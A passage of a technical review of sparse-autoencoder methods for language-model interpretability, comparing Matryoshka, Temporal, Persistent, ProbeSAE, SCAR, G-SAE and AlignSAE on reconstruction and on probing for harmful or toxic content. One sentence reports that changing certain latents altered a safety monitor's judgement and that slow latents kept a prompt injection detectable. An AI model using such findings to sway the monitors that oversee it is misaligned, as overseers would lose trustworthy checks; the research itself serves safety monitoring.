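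In the example above, suppose the general latent is in the first group and the weapons latent is in the last. On a weapons request, the first four reconstructions can't use the weapons latent. Each has a squared error of 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, so absorption now adds 4 to the loss for every weapons request. Absorption lowers the total loss only if another latent can use the free place to reduce the loss by more than 4.

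The general latent may still not match "harmful" exactly, because the first four reconstructions have no weapons latent. This favours the same kind of mixing as when an SAE has no latent for a concept. If the general latent adds the same vector on every harmful request and no other latent corrects it, the loss is lowest when that vector is $h+0.35w$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to $h$. The latent still fires on every harmful request, so its probe loss stays at zero. The nested losses can make reconstruction worse in this way, because the full reconstruction then contains some "weapons" on requests about other kinds of harm.

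Bussmann and colleagues give a real example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on girls' names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but also kept a general latent without such gaps.

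They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and a letter took one latent on average instead of three. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, except in Matryoshka SAEs.

Spelling is not a high-level concept, so the probing results matter more here. Bussmann and colleagues fitted single-latent probes for 35 yes-or-no tasks on professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, using each latent's average value over the text. Matryoshka did better than BatchTopK at all five L0 settings, from 20 to 320, and scored highest of all seven architectures at the lower settings. This is SAEBench's older and noisier test, but winning all five would happen about 3% of the time by chance. The clear advantages they report on SCR and TPP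 count for less, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends against using those tests.

Better evidence comes from artificial activations. In tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and the best direction match, despite poor reconstruction. Both results held when the researchers changed how the directions were correlated and how often they occurred. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but scored poorly on both F1 and direction match. When the researchers packed the directions closer together, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their latents got worse.

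Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage over other architectures on a model trained only on chess, where the board state supplies a list of concepts to look for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that separate training runs are not guaranteed to produce the same useful latents. A general latent for harm in one SAE could therefore be missing from another trained with the same settings.

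*Tree SAE* makes the hierarchy more explicit by learning pairs of "parent" and "child" latents. Earlier methods looked for pairs in which the child fires only when the parent does. Tree SAE adds a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction, since a latent can fire only when another does without being a more specific version of it. It found many more parent-child pairs than existing SAEs and performed competitively on several benchmarks.

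### Rewarding latents that stay on

The subject of a text usually stays the same from one word to the next, while parts of speech and punctuation keep changing. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate meaning from syntax. It reserves the first 20% of the latents for high-level concepts and trains them to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as in a two-level Matryoshka SAE. It also adds a loss that is lower when these latents have similar values on neighbouring tokens.

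A penalty on change alone would be lowest if the latents had the same values on every token of every text, which would make them useless. The added loss therefore also compares different texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level latents on token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. For each text in a batch, the loss includes

$$-\ln\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

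and a mirror image of this term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. With two texts in the batch, latents that are identical everywhere give a loss of $\ln2=0.693$. Latents that are constant within each text but have nothing in common between the two give 0.313, the lowest possible value. The low-level latents have no such term and are free to represent whatever the others leave out.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They used exam questions with three kinds of label: the question's subject (such as medicine or European history), the question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. With probes on 1 to 20 latents, Temporal SAEs did significantly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at identifying the subject and the question, and about as well at identifying the part of speech. Results on Wikipedia and another collection of web text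 followed the same pattern.

They also varied the method on Pythia, using five-latent probes. The table gives changes from the standard version.

| Change to the method | Variance explained | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise change between tokens, without comparing texts | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Compare with a random earlier token, not the previous one | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
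| Reserve 50% of latents for high-level concepts | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Reserve 10% | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Comparing texts therefore improves the subject score by 0.07 and lowers variance explained by about 0.01. The gain on the source question is less impressive, because the loss directly trains latents to be similar within a text and different between texts.

Steadiness can separate meaning from syntax, but not a general meaning from a narrow one. A text about anthrax is about anthrax throughout, so a latent for anthrax is as steady as a latent for harm. Accordingly, the new loss didn't reduce absorption. Bhalla and colleagues measured a mean rate of 0.24 for Temporal SAEs and 0.22 for their two-level Matryoshka SAEs. They say that Temporal SAEs split fewer concepts, but they report 2.19 latents per letter for Temporal and 1.96 for Matryoshka. Both differences are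 small compared with the variation between letters.

Their safety case study uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the one they preferred. They compared each latent's average value on the rejected and preferred replies in the harmlessness part of the dataset. The latents with the largest differences included ones for crime and malicious activities, violent or aggressive behaviour, and etiquette. A Matryoshka SAE produced less relevant latents, such as one for bicycle components.

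The Temporal SAE also had latents for transition words and formal language. Using these, the researchers found a bias in the data. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38, because people had often chosen a short, irrelevant reply over a longer one that complied with a harmful request. This is a good use of latents, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't measure how well any latent separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the relevant latents cover only particular kinds of harm.

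They strengthened 30 of the latents one at a time to test whether the latents affect the model's output. The high-level latents changed the subject of the text while keeping it more coherent than latents from other SAEs did. At one high strength setting, a latent for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the corresponding latent from a Matryoshka SAE produced a string of digits.

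Steady latents may also raise false alarms. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some latents from an earlier text kept firing in a later one. They suggest that the model itself may still be carrying the earlier context. A monitor that uses such a latent could flag a harmless request because of what came before it.

### Longer memory and longer passages

Deciding in advance that 20% of the latents should be steady is somewhat arbitrary. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead train the SAE to learn how long each latent should last. They first found that after a latent in an ordinary SAE fires, the model's activation stays partly aligned with that latent's direction, and that this alignment lasts longer in real documents than in sentences shuffled between documents. The model therefore keeps some information that an SAE reading one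 token at a time doesn't make explicit.

Their SAE gives each latent $j$ a running value, or state:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_jh_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's ordinary value on token $t$, and $\lambda_j$ is a number learned for that latent. The decoder uses the states instead of the ordinary values. With $\lambda_j=0.9$, the state decays by half in about 7 tokens, and with $\lambda_j=0.99$, in about 69. Most latents' states decayed quickly, and a few decayed slowly.

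A linear probe on the slowest latents predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen using subject labels. Luo and colleagues also found that the slow latents kept a prompt injection detectable over long contexts, and that changing these latents altered a monitor's judgement. These results are encouraging for safety monitoring, but the evidence on subjects concerns a group of latents rather than individual latents. A slow latent can also represent a narrow topic, for the same reason that a latent in a Temporal SAE can.

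Another approach is to encode activations averaged over many tokens instead of those of single tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages over a turn of a conversation, which suits labels that apply to a whole request. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, average over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average for its input passage. Their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average for a neighbouring passage, which should reward it for representing what the two passages share, such as their subject, rather than their exact words.

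They trained both kinds of SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and ran a blinded test on 1,000 random latents from each. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function, and no simple surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the match. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8% of the sampled latents passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. The difference is far too large to be due to which latents were sampled. But a latent can pass this test and still cover only a small part of any concept that people would label.

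Two other results suggest that the new latents depend less on wording. The first task was to find another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. The Cross-Chunk SAE put the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE. The second was to detect where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, after the researchers had removed giveaway words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk found 66% of these places, while the two token-level SAEs found under 5%. Alarming vocabulary commonly misleads safety probes, and it might mislead such SAEs less if the same held for harmful requests.

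### Reconstruction and probing side by side

The table compares the methods at the widths and L0 settings their developers used. In the third column, the figures for other SAEs are at the same width and L0.

| Method | Width and L0 | Variance explained | Evidence about concepts | One latent or a group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (Gemma-2-2B) | 65,536 and 40 | 70% (BatchTopK 72%) | Single-latent accuracy above BatchTopK's | One for first letters; better single latents for broader labels |
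| Temporal (Gemma-2-2B) | About 16,000 and 20 | 75% (Matryoshka 75%, BatchTopK 76%) | Better on subject and source question | Probes on 1 to 20 latents |
| Persistent (Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B) | 16,384 and 20 | Within the range of standard SAEs | Slowest latents predict the subject well | A group |
| Mean-Chunk (Qwen3.5-9B-Base) | 65,536 and 128 per passage | 93.8%, but of passage averages | Twice as many high-level latents as BatchTopK | Single latents, judged without concept labels |

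The Matryoshka SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% for BatchTopK, so its reconstruction error is about 7% higher. Some of this extra error may not affect the language model's predictions. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well with either SAE at the larger L0 settings. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

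Bhalla and colleagues claim that their Temporal SAE doesn't sacrifice reconstruction quality. On Gemma, this is true compared with a Matryoshka SAE, but the error is about 4% higher than BatchTopK's. On Pythia, the Temporal SAE explained 94% of the variance and the other two explained 95%, so its error was roughly a fifth higher, though rounding makes that figure uncertain.

The Persistent SAE's score also needs qualifying, because its limit of 20 applies only to the latents that fire on the current token, while the decoder also uses states left over from earlier tokens. When Luo and colleagues allowed the decoder only 20 states per token, its reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard SAEs. The Mean-Chunk figure can't be compared with the others, because an average over a passage leaves out token-level details that the other SAEs have to reconstruct.

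Researchers can choose how much reconstruction quality to give up. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, the language model's predictions from the reconstructions became about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same trade-off for SAEs on video models, where both the nested loss and the loss for steadiness compete with reconstruction for a limited number of active latents. Choosing the best setting is hard because benchmarks rank similar SAEs differently. In Chanin's audit, rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for four versions of Matryoshka.

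None of these losses gives special weight to harm. A latent has to reduce reconstruction error a lot to get a place in the first group of a Matryoshka SAE. This favours common concepts, and Bussmann and colleagues found that the early latents fired more often. If harmful requests are rare in the training data, a latent for harm can do little to reduce the error. Training on more harmful text, as Bricken and colleagues did with biology, would increase the harm direction's effect on the loss. But it would also make separate latents for fraud, poisoning and weapons more useful for reducing the error, and a latent that covers all three would reduce it only to the extent that the model represents them with a shared direction.

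## Can labels be built into training without making reconstruction worse?

A Matryoshka or Temporal SAE will learn a latent for harm only if that latent helps to reconstruct activations or stays steady through a text. Researchers who have labels can instead add them to the training loss. Kulkarni (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, argues for this in image models, because users otherwise have to search through the SAE's latents with no guarantee that any of them suits the task.

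Researchers can add a labelled latent to a finished SAE without affecting its output, so it is easy to avoid the risk that matching human labels will make the SAE reconstruct activations less well.

### A labelled latent that costs nothing

Take a finished SAE and a dense probe for harmful requests that reads the same activations, with weights $v$ and constant $c$. Now add one latent to the SAE. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is $v$, its encoder constant is $c$, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is all zeros. This gives

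$$\pi_{\text{new}}=v\cdot x+c,\qquad \hat x_{\text{new}}=\hat x+z_{\text{new}}\cdot 0=\hat x$$

The reconstruction of each input is unchanged, so the reconstruction error is too. A single-latent probe on $\pi_{\text{new}}$ with $w=1$ and $b=0$ makes the same predictions as the dense probe, so it has the same loss. No probe on a single pre-activation can have a lower training loss than the best dense probe, so this SAE has the lowest possible probe loss.

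The trick needs small adjustments for some SAEs. In a TopK SAE, the new latent could displace another from the $k$ largest. Dividing $v$ and $c$ by a million prevents this, and the probe can compensate by multiplying $w$ by a million. The latent then practically never fires, so L0 stays the same. If the test uses thresholded values, the latent must fire. Exempting it from the TopK rule and adding a constant large enough to keep it positive on every example ensures this, but raises L0 by one.

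In the DeepMind experiment, this would have given the SAE a single latent for harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.999 on the OOD set. That wouldn't show that the SAE had learned the concept, because setting the latent to zero, or to a hundred times its usual value, leaves $\hat x$ unchanged and so can't affect the model's behaviour. A low probe loss with unchanged reconstruction is therefore a weak result. It is harder to make a labelled latent that helps reconstruct the activation and changes the model's behaviour when altered.

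### Giving the latent something to write

Suppose the new latent may have a decoder vector $d$. Let $r=x-\hat x$ be the part of the activation that the finished SAE leaves out, let $z$ be the new latent's value, and let $\mathbb E$ stand for the average over activations. The reconstruction error is then

$$\mathbb E\lVert r-zd\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert r\rVert^2-2\,d\cdot\mathbb E[zr]+\lVert d\rVert^2\,\mathbb E[z^2]$$

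Suppose we add a new latent with activation $z$ and decoder vector $d$ to an SAE, and let $r$ be the input minus the SAE's original reconstruction. The mean squared error $\mathbb E[\lVert r-zd\rVert^2]$ is lowest when $d=\mathbb E[zr]/\mathbb E[z^2]$, which reduces it by $\lVert\mathbb E[zr]\rVert^2/\mathbb E[z^2]$. This reduction is never negative, so a latent with a nonzero decoder vector need not make reconstruction worse, at least on the data used to choose $d$. For example, if the SAE leaves out $0.3h$ on every harmful request, where $h$ is a direction of length 1, and the new latent is 1 on those requests and 0 elsewhere, the best decoder vector is $0.3h$. It lowers the squared error by 0.09 on each harmful request.

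If the existing latents already reconstruct the harm direction accurately, $\mathbb E[zr]$ is close to zero, and so is the best $d$. The labelled latent is then redundant. To make the reconstruction depend on it, training has to change the other latents as well, and this can make reconstruction worse. A fair estimate of how much worse should compare the labelled SAE with an unlabelled one of the same width and L0, because the unlabelled SAE could use the extra active latent for whatever reduces the error most.

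A good direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for writing it. Suppose an activation has two entries, where the first is the label plus random noise and the second is the same noise alone. A probe that subtracts the second entry from the first recovers the label perfectly, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. But the label affects only the first entry, so a latent that writes the concept should write $(1,0)$. Adding the probe's direction would also change the second entry.

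### ProbeSAE

In 2026, Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, in *ProbeSAE*, fine-tuned existing SAEs with a loss that includes a classification term:

$$\mathcal L=\text{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0+\beta\,\text{BCE}\big(\sigma(w\cdot z+b),\,y\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. BCE is the cross-entropy of a probe that takes all the latents as input, and $\beta$ is the weight on this classification term. The classification term depends on the encoder but not on the decoder, so it does not require the latents that predict the label to contribute to the reconstruction.

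The researchers started from public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents respectively. For each task, they fine-tuned the SAEs on 100,000 texts, half of them positive. The toxicity texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and the sentiment texts came from Sentiment140, a collection of tweets. They chose $\beta$ on validation data. The table gives AUROC on test texts from the same two collections and $R^2$, the share of variance the fine-tuned SAE explains.

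| Task, model and layer | Original SAE | Fine-tuned with labels | Dense probe | $R^2$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma, layer 13 | 0.813 | 0.867 | 0.806 | 0.894 |
| Toxicity, Gemma, layer 16 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.803 | 0.906 |
| Toxicity, Llama, layer 17 | 0.830 | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.930 |
| Sentiment, Gemma, layer 24 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.934 |
| Sentiment, Llama, layer 17 | 0.712 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.956 |

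The gains are substantial, especially on Llama, where the original SAEs were well behind the dense probe. On Gemma's toxicity task, the original SAE already did slightly better than the dense probe. Probes on thresholded values work more like a small neural network, so they can exceed the dense probe's score, which Malandri and colleagues call an upper bound. Here the encoder learns from the labels too, so a small neural network trained on the same 100,000 texts would be a fairer baseline.

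The $R^2$ values look respectable, but they don't show how much the labels affect reconstruction. Comparing them with the original SAEs' values would help, but fine-tuning on ToxiGen without labels would probably improve the reconstruction of ToxiGen texts, which could hide any worsening caused by the classification term. The best baseline is a run with $\beta=0$, which uses the same texts but ignores the labels.

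Malandri and colleagues released 16 runs with $\beta=0$, one for each labelled SAE. The files for these runs contain $R^2$, but the results summary released with the models doesn't report it for them or for the original SAEs. Without that comparison, the summary doesn't support a claim that the labels left reconstruction intact. Even a small difference in $R^2$ could matter. On layer 13 of Gemma, the labelled SAE has an $R^2$ of 0.894, so it leaves 10.6% of the variance unexplained. If the $\beta=0$ run had an $R^2$ of 0.904, the labels would have raised the reconstruction error by about 10%.

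The same runs are needed to interpret the gains in AUROC. Fine-tuning on chat data without labels closed about half the gap in the DeepMind experiment, so some of ProbeSAE's improvement may come from training on additional relevant text.

ProbeSAE's results also don't show that a single latent represents the concept, because the probe takes the whole code as input. The classification term can fall almost to zero even if the concept is split evenly over five latents, so training doesn't favor a single latent that fires on all the toxic texts.

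### Choosing the latent in advance

An earlier method ties the label to a particular latent. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, reserved one latent for a concept and trained the SAE with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}+\text{CE}\big(\sigma(\pi_0),\,y\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reserved latent's pre-activation and CE is cross-entropy. Every token gets the label of the whole text. The second term is the cross-entropy from probe loss with $w=1$ and $b=0$, so training directly lowers the quantity that the test measures.

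The researchers trained SAEs on the output of a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, with separate runs for toxicity, Shakespearean style, and safe versus unsafe text. Each text's safety label was the majority vote of five labels. They used decision trees to classify texts from their latents. To reach an F1 of 0.9, the trees needed up to 98% fewer nodes with SCAR than with an SAE trained without the label term.

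Multiplying SCAR's toxicity latent by −100 reduced the toxicity of the model's output by about 15% on average and hardly changed its scores on standard benchmarks. Doing the same to the best toxicity latent from the unlabelled SAE made the model produce strings of repeated characters. SCAR's decoder vector for toxicity is therefore not zero and points in a useful direction.

*SCAR* does not report reconstruction error. During the benchmark tests, the SAE's output replaced the feed-forward block's output, so the good scores are indirect evidence that reconstruction was adequate. But 2,048 latents were active on each token, half the number of entries in the activation. Reconstruction is much easier with that many active latents than with the 50 or so in a typical sparse SAE.

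The same group's next method, G-SAE (Guided SAE), reserves one latent for each of several concepts. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal data, such as names and phone numbers. The paper also introduces a score for how well one latent captures a concept. Part of the score is isolation, defined as $2(a_0-a_1)$, where $a_0$ is the accuracy of the best single latent and $a_1$ is the accuracy of the best one left after removing it. Isolation is 1 if the first latent is perfect and the rest are no better than guessing.

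The table compares G-SAE with SAEs trained on the same texts without labels. The accuracies of the next-best latents are calculated from the published isolation scores, and the last row gives average accuracies across the 24 kinds of personal data.

| Concept | Best latent, no labels | Best latent, G-SAE | Next-best latent, G-SAE | Reconstruction error, no labels | Reconstruction error, G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
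| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.328 | 0.407 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.351 | 0.350 |
| Personal data | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.131 | 0.264 |

G-SAE's best latents are clearly more accurate than the unlabelled SAE's, and for each of the 26 concepts the best latent was the one reserved for it. But G-SAE's second-best latent predicts the concept about as well as the unlabelled SAE's best latent. The labels seem to have added a good latent without removing the concept from the others, which appending a dense probe would also do. An appended probe with an accuracy of 0.91 next to an existing latent with 0.71 would have an isolation of 0.40, slightly above the 0.39 that Härle and colleagues report for personal data. Their score uses only the latents' values, so it would not detect a zero decoder vector.

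Härle and colleagues say that G-SAE achieves its gains without reducing fidelity. Their measurements support this for Shakespearean style, but reconstruction error rose by 24% for toxicity and doubled for personal data. However, the language model predicted text better from G-SAE's reconstructions than from the unlabelled SAE's on two of the three datasets, including personal data. They also acknowledge that giving the labels more weight made reconstruction slightly worse in earlier experiments.

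All of these SAEs reconstructed activations fairly poorly, because the researchers trained them only on the concept datasets. On a scale where 1 means the language model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, they scored between 0.57 and 0.81. A public SAE for the same language model, trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text, scored 0.991. The public SAE's best toxicity latent had an accuracy of 0.79 without labels, about the same as G-SAE's 0.78. Part of G-SAE's advantage on toxicity may therefore come from comparing it with a weak SAE trained without labels.

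A more realistic experiment started from the public SAE and fine-tuned it with labels:

| Concept | Training | Best latent's accuracy | Language-model score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Public SAE | 0.79 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Toxicity | Fine-tuned, 100 epochs | 0.83 | 0.976 | 0.003 |
| Personal data | Public SAE | 0.64 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Personal data | Fine-tuned, 25 epochs | 0.74 | 0.950 | 0.005 |
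| Personal data | Fine-tuned, 100 epochs | 0.76 | 0.897 | 0.008 |

For toxicity, the reported reconstruction errors are rounded too heavily to tell whether error barely rose or more than doubled. For personal data, it at least tripled. Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 25 epochs, and training for another 75 mainly made reconstruction worse, so stopping early would be sensible. No model was fine-tuned without labels, so the increase in error could also come from training for so long on a narrow set of texts.

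### AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) put more effort into making the chosen latents have an effect. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and trained GPT-2 to answer questions about them. These six kinds of fact, or relations, were the concepts. The SAE has one reserved latent for each relation and 10,000 free latents for everything else.

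They first trained the SAE without labels and then added three terms to its loss. If $z_c$ holds the reserved latents and $z_f$ the free ones, the full loss is

$$\lambda_0\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert z\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,\text{CE}\big(\text{softmax}(z_c),\text{relation}\big)+\lambda_3\lVert\text{corr}(z_c,z_f)\rVert^2+\lambda_4\,\text{CE}\big(V(z_c),\text{answer}\big)$$

The $\lambda_2$ term rewards the SAE when the correct reserved latent is higher than the other five. The $\lambda_3$ term penalises correlations between reserved and free latents, so that the free ones don't carry the same information. In the last term, a small network $V$ predicts the answer from the reserved latents.

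On layer 6, the most active reserved latent was the correct one for every test question with familiar phrasing and for 91% of questions with new phrasing. This measure is less strict than probe loss because it only compares the six latents on each question. For example, the employer and city latents might have activations of 2 and 1 on a question about an employer, and 3 and 4 on a question about a city. The more active latent is correct both times, but the employer latent is more active on the city question than on the employer question. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, since on average nearly all of the reserved latents' activity for each relation was in one latent.

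The swap test is more demanding. The researchers asked, for example, when a person was born, and added the university latent's decoder vector to the model's activation. The swap succeeded only if the model then named that person's actual university. On layer 6, 85% of swaps succeeded when the researchers multiplied the vector by 2, compared with 54% at a strength of 1 and 23% at 10. In three-quarters of the swaps that failed at a strength of 2, the model still gave the right kind of answer, such as a university, but the wrong one. The paper's abstract gives a higher success rate for swaps, 94.8%.

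The most informative results come from leaving out one term at a time. Guessing would find the right latent 17% of the time.

| Training | Right latent, new phrasing | Successful swaps | Strength with the most successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| Without the relation term | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Without the correlation penalty | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| Without the answer term | 17% | 72% | 100 |

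Without the correlation penalty, the reserved latents still predicted the relation fairly well, but altering them had almost no useful effect. They behaved much like an appended probe with a zero decoder vector. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to information leaking into the free latents. This makes sense, because if the free latents can write the relation into the reconstruction, the reserved ones don't have to. Without the answer term, the reserved latents predicted the relation no better than guessing, yet strong interventions on them usually worked, an influence that a probe would have missed.

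A second task, with 20 relations, required two steps, such as naming the classmate of someone's mentor. In this task, the researchers also tried to change the model's answers with a linear probe's directions. The probe classified the relations almost perfectly, but swaps with its directions succeeded less often than swaps with AlignSAE. This is good evidence that a direction can identify a concept very well without being the best one for changing it.

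The mean squared reconstruction error was 0.074 on layer 6 and 0.000065 on layer 0, and Yang and colleagues attribute the higher error to organising the latents by concept. But they used the same labels on both layers, so the labels alone can't explain the difference. Activations also vary in size from layer to layer, which affects the raw squared error. Comparing SAEs trained with and without labels on the same layer would be a much better way to measure how labels affect reconstruction.

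When the researchers skipped the first, unlabelled stage of training, the reconstruction loss rose from 0.026 to 0.041, while the reserved latents still identified the relation about equally well. Some of the difference in loss may come from the extra training in the first stage, but it seems better to let an SAE learn to reconstruct activations before adding labels.

It is unclear how well AlignSAE would work for unsafe requests. Each question in the main experiment clearly concerns exactly one relation, but a request can involve several kinds of harm or none, and annotators often disagree. Yang and colleagues leave fuzzier concepts like these for future work.

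### Testing a latent on what it was trained to do

Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs without labels, so a latent that predicted a label well was some evidence that training for reconstruction and sparsity had made the SAE learn the concept. SCAR and G-SAE train a reserved latent on the labels, so a low cross-entropy on the training examples shows only that the optimiser worked. The reserved latent's encoder has one weight for every entry in the activation, so it can overfit the labels as badly as a dense probe can. If the labels follow an artefact such as question marks, the latent will learn the artefact.

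Choosing the latent in advance helps with testing because it avoids a search through millions of latents, which could turn up a match by chance. But a labelled latent can't show whether harmful intent is one of the model's own concepts, because training could produce a good latent even if it isn't. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. They take their results as evidence that the model encodes the relations in a form that a linear classifier can read, but say that the one-to-one match between relations and latents comes from the supervision and may not reflect how the model organises the relations.

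To make the score informative again, researchers need examples not used in training, preferably from another source and labelled by a different method. Härle and colleagues trained SCAR's toxicity latent on one dataset and tested it on ToxicChat. The latent's value rose steadily with the toxicity of the text, while the best latent from the unlabelled SAE barely changed. However, the toxicity scores for both datasets came from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier that the researchers also used to measure the effect on the model's output. The latent may therefore have partly learned that classifier's biases. The researchers tested the safe-versus-unsafe latent only on the dataset it came from.

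They also need a control run that differs from the labelled run only in the label term, with the same texts, starting SAE and amount of training. They should compare the two runs' probe loss and reconstruction error. A second control, trained with shuffled labels, shows how far overfitting alone can lower the loss on the training examples.

Interventions can show whether the latent does more than predict the label, but their strength matters. G-SAE's steering test rescales the decoder vector to the length of the activation before adding it. A latent whose decoder vector is too small to contribute much to the reconstruction could therefore pass if the vector pointed the right way. On toxicity, G-SAE scored 0.98 on a measure that combines low toxicity with good grammar and coherence. The unlabelled SAE scored 0.95, and a simple steering vector made without an SAE scored 0.97, so the labels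 added little. Ablating the latent is a more direct check. If the latent contributes to the reconstruction, ablating it should raise the reconstruction error on texts that contain the concept and change the model's behaviour on them. Ablating a latent with a zero decoder vector would have neither effect.

The other latents need testing too, since improving the labelled one may make them worse. Härle and colleagues ran SAEBench's single-latent probing test, whose tasks are different from the concepts they had labelled. G-SAE's accuracy was 0.012 lower than the unlabelled SAE's for toxicity and 0.007 higher for the other two datasets. These differences are probably noise, so by this measure the labels had no effect on the latents for other concepts. The absorption results are more worrying, because the mean absorption fraction rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for toxicity and from 0.06 to 0.41 for personal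 data, though it barely changed for Shakespearean style. If these are plain fractions, as the name suggests, higher values mean more absorption, but Härle and colleagues mark higher values as better.

Researchers could also train an SAE with labels for only some of the concepts they care about and use the rest for testing. For example, they could train with labels for fraud and poisoning, then measure the probe loss for threats. Since training used no labels for threats, a lower loss than in the matching unlabelled run would be evidence that the labels had improved the SAE beyond the labelled concepts.
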